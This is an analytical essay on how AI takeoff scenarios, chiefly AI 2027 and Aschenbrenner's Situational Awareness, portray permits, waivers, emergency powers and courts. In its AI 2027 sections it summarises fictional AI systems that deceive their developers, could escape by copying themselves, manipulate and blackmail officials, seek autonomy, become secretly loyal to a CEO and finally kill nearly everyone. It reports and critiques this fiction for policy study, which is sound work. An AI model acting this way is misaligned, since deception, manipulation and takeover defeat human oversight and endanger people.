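# How published AI takeoff scenarios portray legal barriers falling or holding

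## What counts as a legal barrier, and what a scenario can show

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months to a few years. Researchers and think tanks have published scenarios, which are concrete stories of how such a period could unfold. All of them have to assume something about the law, because companies need permits to build data centers and hospitals need approved equipment, and both requirements still apply when a better model appears.

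Assumptions about legal barriers differ widely. In AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, developers bypass the rules first and the government waives them later. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, law and institutions slow adoption for decades. The disagreement is partly real and partly due to authors having different rules in mind. Here, a legal barrier is any rule that someone must meet, change or evade before building an AI system, releasing it or using it for a task.

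### Rules on building and rules on using

Some rules apply to making a system, however it is later used. A company that wants to build a data center, for example, needs a permit, and often an environmental review and a new power line. On September 30, 2026, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), Senate negotiators unveiled a bipartisan bill to speed up this process. It would give federal agencies two years to finish an environmental impact statement and one year for the shorter environmental assessment, with a 150-day window for lawsuits. It would also add a rule requiring data centers to pay the transmission costs that their demand creates. Congress had not passed the bill by late October.

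Training rules are the other kind of building rule. They restrict the computation itself, for instance by capping the computing power a developer may use to train a model. They apply even if nobody uses the model, just as a ban on making fireworks at home applies even if nobody lights one.

Rules on use apply when somebody wants to put a finished system to work. A pharmacy may not sell a new drug until a regulator has approved it, and software that diagnoses disease often needs similar approval. Professional licensing applies to the person, so someone who has read every medical textbook still may not write prescriptions without a license. Procurement rules govern what public bodies buy. A school district has to invite and compare bids for new buses, and an agency that wants an AI system usually follows a similar process.

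Liability fits the definition less neatly because it forbids nothing in advance. It deters firms through what they or their insurers expect to pay after a mistake. It still counts as a legal barrier, since a hospital that fears a lawsuit may leave a capable system unused, with the same effect as a ban.

One group of rules can hold back AI while the other does not. A company could train a system far beyond human ability while every rule on medical practice stays as it is, and AI capabilities would then take off with little change in medical care. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, professions and public bodies, depends mostly on the rules on use. An author who expects AI research to accelerate and another who expects slow diffusion may therefore both be right.

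### How a barrier stops binding

A rule can stay on the books and cease to matter, so repeal is only one of several routes.

- Repeal. A legislature or agency removes the rule. This tends to be slow and public, and a successor who wants the rule back has to start over.
- Waiver. An official decides not to apply a rule that stays on the books, as when a city lets restaurants put tables on the sidewalk for a summer without the usual permit. Often the rule itself contains the clause that allows this.
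- Non-enforcement. Nobody announces anything, but the agency brings no cases. Most drivers know how far above the speed limit they can go. The company that relies on this takes a risk, because the next administration can start enforcing.
- Preemption. A higher level of government displaces the laws of a lower one, for example when a national statute overrides those of the states.
- Emergency powers. A president or minister gains authority, usually for a limited time, that ordinary law withholds.
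- A special economic zone, meaning a bounded area in which the government relaxes or replaces the ordinary rules.
- Activity that the rule never covered. Health inspectors visit restaurants and leave home kitchens alone. In the same way, a rule that applies on the day of release does not reach internal deployment, a developer's use of an AI system inside its own company.

Only the last route requires no action by officials. A developer can take it alone, and outsiders may not learn of it for months.

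The Defense Production Act comes up wherever the scenarios involve emergency powers. This 1950 US law lets the president direct private production and supplies for national defense, mainly by requiring companies to fill government contracts first and by financing new capacity through loans, purchases and subsidies. Most of its powers expire on a fixed date unless Congress renews them.

The Defense Production Act is narrower than it was in 1950. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023) traces the Act to the war powers laws of 1941 and 1942. The original version also allowed the president to requisition property, ration consumer goods and fix wage and price ceilings, but Congress let the titles on requisition and on prices and wages lapse in 1953. A scenario in which the state nationalizes AI developers, by taking ownership or full control of them, therefore needs a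 legal basis other than the 1950 requisition power.

Congress may narrow the Act further. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would let the president put government contracts ahead of other orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Meanwhile, Congress has kept the Act in force through short extensions. Its powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, and a draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) would have moved the date to December 11. The extension evidently went through, since President Trump used the Act in October.

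That use combined an emergency-type power with a waiver. On October 22 the president determined that oil production and refining were essential to national defense and invoked Section 303 of the Act, which covers purchases and subsidies. The section normally requires written notice to congressional committees, and an act of Congress once spending on a given shortfall passes $50 million. The law firm Akin, in *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026), says the decision waived statutory requirements under that section to expand capacity faster. The Straits Times, in *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, reported that the president's memo listed permitting bottlenecks among the reasons for acting. But Section 303 only authorizes spending, and invoking it did not change the permitting rules.

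It is also unclear how much fuel the money can buy. Tom Kloza, an adviser to Gulf Oil, told CBS News in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* that American refineries have no slack and need months to bring idle units back. If he is right, refining capacity is the binding constraint, meaning that loosening any other limit would change little. Similarly, waiving an environmental review does not speed up a data center that is waiting for electrical transformers, so a legal barrier's fall in a scenario may not explain what happens next.

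Authors who expect barriers to fall usually point to race pressure, the belief that a rival country or company will gain a decisive lead if one's own side slows down. But race pressure can also raise barriers. To keep chips and trained models from a rival, a government can use export controls, secrecy rules and staff vetting, all of which can slow developers at home as well. It is also unclear whether a scare would raise or lower barriers. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, notes that a catastrophic misuse of AI could affect the odds of an arms race or of a treaty. The treaty it describes would be the strongest kind of training rule, binding at least twenty countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, to restrict the development of models above a set threshold.

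### Forecasts, explorations and recommendations

A scenario may be a forecast, a claim about what will probably happen that events can prove wrong. AI 2027 leans toward forecasting because it rests on its authors' own forecasts of timelines and takeoff, although it has two endings.

An exploratory scenario makes a weaker claim, that a future is possible and worth preparing for. The Centre for Future Generations built a set of these, *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. Its staff began with 25 factors that could shape AI's course and cut them to nine, including automated AI research, a clear front-runner and the treaty just described. Treating each factor as a yes or a no gave them 512 combinations. They discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into roughly ten typical futures. They call the result "not predictive". For example, they dropped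 the futures in which powerful open models circulate without large-scale misuse, and they say they did so because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because those futures are unlikely. Counting how many of the remaining scenarios contain an event therefore doesn't measure how probable it is.

Of the nine factors, only the treaty is a legal barrier, and it governs building AI systems rather than using them. Product approval, licensing and liability are absent. The centre considered rapid uptake by users but left it out because it saw uptake as a consequence of how capable and well-aligned the systems are, who develops them and how hard the developers compete. That is a defensible simplification for a study of frontier development, but it means the nine factors don't show whether a medical licensing board, for example, would delay adoption.

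A recommendation describes a future because its author wants people to bring it about. A proposal for an international AI laboratory may include dates, treaties and officials, and so look like a forecast. Evidence that the plan is unworkable or undesirable counts against it much more than the fact that no government is pursuing it. Readers who mistake a recommendation for a forecast will take an author's hope that governments impose or lift a rule as evidence that they will.

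### Why a detailed story is less probable than its parts

A story comes true only if every detail in it does. For two details A and B, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Since P(B given A) cannot exceed 1, A and B together can never be more probable than A alone, whether or not the two are connected.

In an invented chain of five steps, a developer automates most of its research by a certain date, its government believes that a rival is close behind, the government waives a particular rule, the courts let the waiver stand, and hospitals adopt the system within months. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, which is generous, the whole chain has a chance of about 33%. At 90% a step, the chance is still only about 59%.

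Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely, even though it cannot make it more likely. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, although the second event is a special case of the first and cannot be more likely. Each person saw only one version, so no one compared the two directly. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by supplying a reason for it.

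Adding a motive has the same effect. Tversky and Kahneman gave students a sketch of a man under police investigation and asked them to rank several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above the finding that he was a drug addict. When it also said he had done so to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did. In many takeoff stories, the motive is race pressure. "The government waives the rule because China is three months behind" sounds more likely than "the government waives the rule", but it cannot be more likely. An essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning, applies this to futurists, who can make a detailed history of the future more convincing by adding claims that make it less probable.

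A scenario can be improbable even when the general claim behind it is likely. Suppose that a rule could stop binding by any of the seven routes above, each with an independent 10% chance. (Real routes are not independent, since the same political mood could open several at once.) The chance that at least one opens is then 52%, while a story about any particular one describes a 10% event. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that thinking in scenarios leads people to favor outcomes that follow from a sequence of likely steps over equally probable ones that can come about in many unlikely ways. The same applies to barriers that hold. Although none would make a compelling story, a lawsuit, a lost vote or a cautious insurer could each keep AI out of some line of work.

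Scenarios are still useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on estimates, as Tversky and Kahneman granted. To estimate probabilities, it is better to judge each legal claim separately, outside the story.

### Four questions for every account

Four questions make the accounts comparable: which barrier is at stake, who removes it or keeps it, under what pressure, and how fast?

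In the oil decision of October 2026, the legal barrier was a set of statutory conditions on spending, which the president waived with one memo. War was driving up fuel prices at the time, and an election was less than two weeks away. The Senate's permitting bill concerns a different barrier, environmental review, which the president cannot rewrite alone. The bill is meant to speed up review, but it would still allow two years for an impact statement. In AI 2027, less than a year passes between the first AI systems that match human experts and superintelligence, so a review that began with the takeoff and met the new deadline could finish a year after the takeoff ended.

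## AI 2027: rules bypassed first and waived later

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI systems to automate its own research. Each model helps build the next, from Agent-1 to Agent-5. DeepCent, a Chinese rival, stays a few months behind. In October 2027 a committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, which may be working against its makers, and the story splits into a race ending and a slowdown ending.

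In AI 2027, nobody repeals or waives any rules for most of 2027. OpenBrain keeps its best models inside the company, where few rules apply to them. The waivers come in 2028, when the AI needs land, factories and robots.

### Legal events up to October 2027

China moves first. By mid-2026, American export controls have left it with about 12% of the world's AI computing power, part of it smuggled. China's leader responds by starting to nationalize AI research and creating a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant for DeepCent's chips and, eventually, its researchers. AI 2027 describes the zone as a way to pool chips and keep secrets, and doesn't mention any relaxed rules there.

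In late 2026 the US Department of Defense begins to hire OpenBrain directly for cyber work, data analysis and research, but bureaucracy and the procurement process slow this down. In a footnote, AI 2027 specifies an Other Transaction Authority agreement, a kind of contract exempt from most federal procurement rules, with a high-priority defense rating. The authors included this detail for concreteness and say they aren't confident in it. The government later gets much of its control over OpenBrain by adding terms to this contract.

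In January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, which might be able to escape and copy itself onto other servers. About 200 employees and 50 officials know what it can do, as do Chinese spies. OpenBrain briefs the government in February because the executive branch is practically the only body that could still stop the company. A staffer gives the president options that go as far as nationalization, but he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract. They come too late to stop China from stealing the model.

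By May in AI 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-3, which codes better than any human, and the British government doesn't know. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment, but the agreement defined deployment as external release. The European Union doesn't know either, because OpenBrain hasn't deployed its best models there. OpenBrain can therefore use Agent-3 internally to develop its next models without informing the UK or the EU.

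Meanwhile, security rules get stricter. The military contract now requires clearances for everyone who works on the models, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people who worry about AI safety and might leak. In August the White House tightens restrictions on chip exports, wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and orders the company to restrict its internet connections further. In 2027, then, race pressure mostly adds rules, some of which slow OpenBrain slightly.

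In July, OpenBrain's American competitors, having fallen behind, push for immediate regulation to slow it down, but they fail because OpenBrain already has the president's support. OpenBrain then releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of Agent-3. Outside testers received the model only a week earlier, and OpenBrain releases it even though one of them found that, after further training on public data about biological weapons, it could give amateurs effective instructions. AI 2027 offers the technical reassurance that users can't easily trick the model into misbehaving while it runs on OpenBrain's own servers. It mentions no official whose approval the company needed.

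In August, the government has a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act if America's lead is in danger. It would take the trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. AI 2027 concedes in a footnote that this would be a political and legal "nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted. This understates the obstacle, because the Act no longer includes a requisition power.

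In October a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo about Agent-4's suspected disloyalty. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and researchers, and many legislators say stopping AI is their top priority. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. None of this produces a statute. The White House instead amends OpenBrain's military contract to create an Oversight Committee of government employees and company leaders. It also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but gives up the idea after employees protest. The committee decides what happens next by a vote, with ten votes in total.

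### Why the law arrives late

Most rules that could slow a powerful AI system apply when someone outside the company uses it. OpenBrain's decisive step is to use Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 for its own research, which requires no customer, license or product approval. Kokotajlo and colleagues also treat this gap in the rules as a cause of public ignorance. OpenBrain cites the danger of its models as a reason to keep them secret, so outsiders' knowledge falls further behind as the models improve.

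Faster research widens the gap between AI development and regulation. In early 2026, AI assistance lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without them. Its progress reaches 4 times the unassisted pace in March 2027, 25 times in August and about 50 times in September, with Agent-4. American agencies often give the public 60 days to comment on a proposed regulation. At the September pace, OpenBrain would make about eight years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress in that time, unless it hit a technical limit first.

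Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's co-authors, explains the reasoning in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), speaking for himself and not the team. He writes that skeptics expect computing power to limit how fast AI improves, and factories and regulations to limit how fast AI changes the economy. If both limits hold, slightly better AI automates slightly more of the economy, including chip factories, which then allows slightly better AI. Each round of this long loop runs into regulation, and the takeoff lasts decades.

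AI 2027 describes a shorter loop. About half of recent AI progress has come from better algorithms, so a developer could speed up a great deal with the chips it already has. Alexander estimates that if AI researchers made algorithmic progress ten times as fast, overall progress would be five times as fast, and superintelligence would follow in about a year. Regulators would then face superintelligence without first having dealt with a series of gradually improving systems.

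The legal conclusion therefore depends on a technical claim, which skeptics dispute because new algorithms need experiments and experiments need chips. The team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but no extra computing power, and Alexander reports that most said "somewhat faster". He expects such small gains to compound. That is weak evidence for a one-year takeoff, since the researchers were guessing about a situation none of them had been in. If experiments turn out to be the main limit on progress, OpenBrain will need more data centers, permits and power lines, and probably more revenue from customers in regulated industries.

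AI 2027 also leaves out permitting and other rules on building. OpenBrain's data centers already draw two gigawatts in late 2025, with construction underway to at least double that during 2026, and no permit, power-line dispute or neighbor's lawsuit delays the work. The scenario may be right that a rich company would overcome these obstacles, but permitting is the legal barrier that a takeoff inside a data center can't avoid.

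### The race ending: permission at every step

In the race ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve its own goals. By November 2027, Agent-5 is asking for more autonomy, which would, among other benefits, let it lobby the government to reduce bureaucratic obstacles for OpenBrain. The committee agrees. China offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development, but the US president refuses because America is winning.

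From December, cabinet members, generals and powerful members of Congress can consult Agent-5 directly, and nearly everyone with access spends hours a day with it. It influences them by giving advice and trading favors. Kokotajlo and colleagues have it mostly follow the rules. It commits a crime, such as blackmailing a stubborn official, only when it is extremely sure that nobody will catch it. By this point the AI has little need to break laws because the people who make and enforce them take its advice.

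OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public by mid-2028, after a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) shows that the model would refuse malicious requests. New medicines arrive every week and pass through the Food and Drug Administration faster than ever, but AI 2027 still calls the pace "excruciatingly slow". The scenario expects drug approval to remain a barrier even in a fast takeoff with a superintelligence advising the government, though it doesn't delay anything that determines the outcome.

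AI 2027 treats factories differently from medicine. Agent-5 persuades the military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. To speed up the arms buildup, the US and China each create special economic zones where AI plans production and "red tape is waived". Race pressure presumably explains the difference, since delaying a cancer drug leads to deaths but doesn't help China win a war.

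AI 2027 spends only half a sentence on the waiving of red tape, the legal change in the scenario that matters most to the physical economy, and doesn't specify who waives the rules or which ones. An American factory has to satisfy federal environmental law, state labor law and local zoning and building codes, among others. A president can't set all of these aside alone. Congress could preempt much of the state and local law, or individual states could cooperate, but AI 2027 describes neither.

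AI 2027 explains the purpose of the zones in an appendix on the robot economy. The appendix starts from the American conversion to war production in the 1940s and assumes that superintelligent managers could convert industry about five times as fast. Existing factories would make robots, the robots would build better factories, and so on. It estimates that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, which suggests that a fully robotic economy might double in size about that quickly. Today's world economy takes around twenty years to double. Growth in the scenario speeds up roughly thirtyfold, which implies a doubling every seven or eight months.

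AI 2027 says that the factor of five takes bottlenecks into account, but it doesn't say how much of the allowance is for law. It also doesn't estimate how fast the robot economy would grow if factories outside the zones, or the zones themselves, had to go through ordinary permitting. The growth estimate assumes the waiver, so it isn't evidence that the waiver would happen.

In this version, the zones produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. By late 2029 they are overcrowded, and governments around the world readily create more because the early investors have become trillionaires. In 2030 the robot economy needs the land where people live. Consensus-1, the AI that has replaced both Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, still asks for permission to expand, although legal procedures stopped constraining anything long before. It gets permission with little trouble because trillions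 of dollars are at stake and it has captured both government and media. A few months later it kills nearly everyone.

### The slowdown ending: the state uses its powers with the companies' consent

In the other ending, public pressure and the committee's own fears lead it to vote 6 to 4 to slow down. Two members changing sides would reverse the result. OpenBrain restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers, finds proof that the model has been deceiving it and shuts the model down. Congress passes a few payments for displaced workers, similar to its Covid pandemic checks. This is the only legislation that AI 2027 explicitly shows Congress passing in either ending.

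OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down, so in November 2027 the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of its five largest American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. AI 2027 calls this a form of soft nationalization, in which the state gains more control without taking ownership. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%, as in the August plan.

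According to a footnote in AI 2027, the courts don't stop the sale because the leaders of the five companies cooperate. They file no lawsuits and accept token payments, and in return they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new leadership structure. This is more plausible than seizure, because a consensual sale needs much less legal power than a forced one. But shareholders, whom AI 2027 doesn't mention, could still sue over the sale of their company's most valuable assets for a token price, even if the chief executive didn't.

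The merged leadership must decide whom the AI should obey. The Oversight Committee grows to between five and ten executives and as many officials, including the president. It takes control of the Spec, the document of goals and rules that OpenBrain trains its models to follow, and the whole committee must approve any change. Every member can read the logs of the others' conversations with the models, which makes it harder for any of them to plot with an AI's help.

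These private rules govern conduct that public law doesn't. In an appendix on power grabs, AI 2027 supposes that a company's Spec tells the AI to follow the chief executive's orders. The chief executive could then order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, which AI 2027 says "would probably not even be illegal". Such an order would concern only the company's internal use of its own system, the same gap that kept London uninformed in May.

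In AI 2027, the US tightens export controls again in December 2027 and requires chips to carry tamper-resistant hardware, including location tracking. In February 2028 the US and China create special economic zones so that AIs can build up a robot economy "without the usual red tape". Superintelligence is still two months away, but the model in use, Safer-3, already outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. OpenBrain, by then worth $10 trillion, starts buying car factories. Converting a tenth of American car production might yield 100,000 robots a month, and AI 2027 projects a million a month by mid-2028 with new designs. The bottleneck at this stage of the scenario is physical, because somebody has to buy, assemble and ship the equipment.

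The FDA changes more in AI 2027's slowdown ending than in its race ending. By October 2028, superintelligent AI "bureaucrats" assist the agency, and cures move through it at unprecedented speed. Drugs still need approval, so the barrier weakens through faster review rather than abolition. How much time this saves depends on how much of the delay is paperwork. A superintelligence can read an application in seconds, but a trial that follows patients for two years still takes two years unless the agency accepts other evidence.

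Elections and Congress also matter more. In March 2028 the committee gives both major parties the same access to Safer-3 for campaign advice, partly from idealism and partly because members might otherwise expose the arrangement. AI 2027 predicts that Congress, the public and the courts would react badly to a committee choosing the next president. That expected reaction restrains the committee before any institution acts, and it is the scenario's clearest case of legal institutions restraining powerful people. The opposition candidate wants Congress to control AI, but the vice president argues that Congress would be too slow and wins the election.

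An appendix describes two possible futures for the committee after the election. It could surrender its power to democratic institutions or use AI to subvert them. The authors think Congress could do little if every AI in government, industry and the military opposed it, but could have real influence if the committee split. They consider both outcomes plausible.

### What the authors argue for and what they only narrate

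The scenario's best-supported political assumption is that a rival is only months behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues support it with estimates of each side's chips, a forecast of how secure the companies are and a step-by-step account of how China steals Agent-2. DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026 and two months in autumn 2027. Without the theft, OpenBrain's lead would probably be longer, and the argument for continuing with Agent-4 would be much weaker.

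AI 2027 also argues that OpenBrain would keep its best models to itself. Further training is still bringing large gains, and a release often comes a few months after the internal results, partly because of safety testing. Alexander adds that a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion would rather spend its resources on research than on products. This is a reasonable inference from the company's incentives, but it doesn't show that governments would leave the legal gap for internal models open. A law that defined deployment to include internal use would close part of it.

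AI 2027 gives its argument about Congress and the courts in one footnote, which describes them as too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. Alexander agrees that a takeoff this fast would leave no time for safety legislation. Both points depend on that speed. The authors say that the progress they place in 2027, from systems that can do most of a research engineer's job to systems that surpass humans at everything, could plausibly go up to five times slower. One year would then become five, enough for at least two congressional elections, and Congress and the courts would no longer be obviously too slow.

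The courts get even less attention, and no judge rules on anything in either ending. The authors admit that seizing data centers is legally difficult, and they remove the difficulty in the slowdown ending by having the companies cooperate. But nobody sues over the special economic zones, the wiretaps or the firing of employees with suspect political views. A single judge can sometimes suspend a government policy within days, so the slowness of courts doesn't fully explain the absence of lawsuits. Secrecy explains part of it, since people can't sue over something they don't know about, but it doesn't explain why no one challenges the zones, which both governments announce publicly.

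AI 2027 mostly narrates the president's compliance without arguing that it is likely. It does explain how OpenBrain benefits from a good relationship with the White House, which can cut red tape, preempt state laws, help with security and perhaps slow down competitors. The president is motivated by fear of China and the advice of people from the tech industry. A different president might weigh those differently, or might distrust OpenBrain. In the story, the president doubts the AI's loyalty, and OpenBrain talks him out of his doubts.

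*My Takeaways From AI 2027* gives the fuller argument for the waivers of 2028. If full automation let an economy grow by 50% a year and half-hearted automation by 25%, a country that delayed for more than a year or so while its rival went ahead would, Alexander writes, be committing slow-motion "national suicide". After five years at those rates, the faster economy would be two and a half times the size of the slower one if they began equal. He considers special zones a natural solution because AIs can build in a random desert, far from the people ordinary regulations protect.

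This serious argument explains why a government would want to waive rules, but it doesn't establish whether the government legally could, or how quickly. Alexander also concedes that zones can't do everything, because the first robots would have to come from existing car factories, staffed by human workers in ordinary cities. He suggests small zones of a few blocks in Detroit, though these would still have neighbors, unions and a city council.

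### How the authors made the scenario and moved its dates

AI 2027 was written one period at a time, by asking what would happen next, and was discarded and restarted many times. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical work. Its authors finished the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same branching point and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. The Defense Production Act is used in this second ending, whose outcome was chosen in advance, so its use is weaker evidence of what they expect a president to do.

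Exercises of this kind can reveal moves a writer would have missed. They are less useful for estimating probability, because the players respond to a situation the organizers set up. The scenario includes no count of how often players in these exercises passed a law, sued or refused a waiver.

The authors have moved their dates later since publication. In July 2025 they updated their model of when an AI system will match the best human coders while working far faster and at lower cost, which happens in March 2027 in the story. The model's median moved a year and a half later, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In November 2025 they added a note that, at publication, 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level general AI but their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2030 for the coding milestone.

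A delay would affect the politics even if the takeoff were just as fast. If every event in the story happened 18 months later, automated coding would arrive in September 2028 and the committee would vote in April 2029, about three months into a new presidential term. The end of the campaign, the transition and the arrival of new officials would fall between those two events. Congress would also have more time to pass laws before the takeoff began.

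AI 2027's predictions for 2025 are specific enough to grade, but they don't test its assumptions about presidents, courts or waivers. They concern AI capability, and the first legal change in the story comes in mid-2026. For instance, the scenario predicted that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 65% on a test of basic computer tasks and 85% on a well-known set of programming problems. Accurate predictions for 2025 would make the scenario more credible only on technology.

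### Objections to the politics

OpenBrain's political success is surprising because the company is very unpopular. In July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of it and 60% disapprove. AI 2027 explains that the White House knows this but fears losing to China more, so it placates voters with job training and unemployment insurance and points to a booming stock market. In the slowdown ending, public anger helps change the committee's vote. The race ending leaves a gap by never mentioning the November 2028 presidential election, which takes up much of the slowdown ending. The explanation may be that, in the race ending, the AI has made politics friendlier and managed job losses so well that people are happy to be replaced.

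Agent-5's skill at persuasion could also look like a plot device for removing any obstacle. The authors reply that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because the officials already want to believe that the AI is safe and already fear China. This reply works for the committee's decisions but less well for the zones, since typical lobbyists rarely get a whole body of regulation waived within months. Alexander relies on more than typical skill when he predicts government support. He argues that persuasion can be learned, so he expects superintelligences to be better at it than people and generally to get what they want.

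"AI 2027" rejects, in two separate appendices, the reading that it advises racing or centralizing power in the White House. It endorses slowing down over racing, but does not endorse many of the other actions in either ending, and it leaves policy proposals for later work. Alexander's one suggestion that bears on law is to require companies to publish their safety cases, which would raise the number of people examining their plans from tens to hundreds. Such a rule could apply even to models that companies never release.

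Alexander doubts that superintelligence could convert the economy in about one year when wartime officials took three, though he defers to his co-authors' research. He also expects AI's hacking to frighten governments before AI can help anyone make a biological weapon, which could bring regulation earlier than in the scenario. He thinks this would put AI companies in the same category as uranium miners, and some regulatory framework might already be in place by the time the more dangerous abilities arrived. In the scenario, the Pentagon learns in February 2027 that Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human hackers, and the only legal result is a few more security terms in a contract.

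## Scenarios in which the government takes control of AI development

In AI 2027, the US government steers OpenBrain mostly by adding terms to a contract. Other authors expect the government to do far more. One predicts a merged national project, and others expect the government to tighten its control over the companies one rule at a time. The AI 2027 team now recommends that the US share control with China.

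### The Project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays about the race to superintelligence. In part IV, "The Project," he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do.

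His scenario starts with a series of shocks. By 2025 or 2026, he expects AI to earn large technology companies more than $100 billion a year and to beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents begin to automate software engineering and other office jobs. The first really frightening demonstration happens along the way, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon or hacking a critical system by itself. He thinks finding Chinese spies in the leading AI companies is fairly likely to help trigger the project, because every member of Congress would have a strong opinion about it.

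The shocks then produce a consensus, first among scientists and then among executives and officials. In 2026 or 2027, people in Washington start asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AI. Aschenbrenner expects the government to respond late and clumsily but on a huge scale, as it did to Covid. The leading companies "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), and Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power. A few hundred researchers move to a secure site. The intelligence explosion is underway by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence arrives by 2030.

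Aschenbrenner leaves the project's legal form open. He thinks literal nationalization is possible but expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the owners of the big data centers. He thinks Congress will probably have to be involved, both to fund the project and to keep it in check, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He never mentions antitrust law, although it is meant to stop all the leading companies in an industry from merging.

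The early steps of this scenario depend on how fast AI improves. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's claims about imminent AGI rest on assumptions that need more scrutiny. But if Aschenbrenner is wrong only about the dates, the politics could still unfold as he describes, a few years later.

The argument that government involvement would lead to a merger is weaker. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply posted online, argues that a technology can matter enormously to the military and stay in private hands. Every tank depends on electricity, steel and computers, but the government is just a customer for these, and often not the largest. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence is more like a nuclear weapon, because a lead of a few months could decide a war. If so, the government would certainly want to control who has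 the most capable systems, but it could do that with guards, vetting and a veto over releases, without merging the companies.

### What happens to ordinary rules

Aschenbrenner calls proposals to license AI systems or set safety standards a category error. He writes that regulation may suit slower AI development, but that an intelligence explosion will be "like fighting a war". His example is deciding whether to delay a training run by three months when safety tests are ambiguous and, according to intelligence reports, China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. No agency could settle this through normal rulemaking, and he wants a chain of command that would treat such tradeoffs as seriously as they require.

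Kokotajlo and colleagues share Aschenbrenner's doubt that lawmaking could keep up with AI development. In their scenario, the AI company continues with little interference, whereas Aschenbrenner concludes that the executive branch should run the work itself.

He trusts the executive branch with this because courts, the constitution and the norms of the officer corps have restrained American governments for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He has a point about the companies. But courts and legislatures restrain a government through lawsuits, hearings and annual budgets, which take months and depend on people knowing what the government is doing. A secret project in which the situation changes every week would escape much of this oversight. Senate confirmation would help choose responsible people but do little to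 supervise them afterwards.

In another essay in the series, on computing clusters, Aschenbrenner complains that permitting, utility regulation, federal rules on transmission lines and environmental review turn projects of a few years into projects of a decade or more. He wants broad deregulation so that companies can build the power plants in America, and he warns that the data centers will otherwise go to dictatorships in the Middle East. In *The Project*, the trillion-dollar cluster goes up "in record-speed", but nobody in the story changes the law. The trillions from Congress wouldn't remove these barriers by themselves, because a spending bill doesn't exempt a power plant from environmental review unless Congress writes the exemption in.

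Rules on using AI, such as medical licensing and product approval, hardly come up in Aschenbrenner's scenario, because military uses come first and civilian ones wait until the danger has passed. The companies in the project, and others, then develop civilian products privately, much as Boeing built bombers before it built the 707 airliner. The scenario therefore gives no reason to expect these rules to fall. If anything, the project itself would be a temporary new barrier, since a hospital couldn't buy a system that the government had reserved for defense.

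### Control that grows lever by lever

Soft nationalization is the main alternative to a single project. Its proponents, also writing in 2024, agree that fear of China will lead the government to get involved, but they consider full consolidation legally, politically and practically unlikely. Private investors had already put more than $1 trillion into the industry. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and had built their long-term plans around their AI research teams, which would be hard to separate from the companies. American policymakers also tend to credit competition for the country's lead, so they might think a takeover would put that lead at risk. Since the government could meet most of its security needs more cheaply, it would take ownership only as a last resort.

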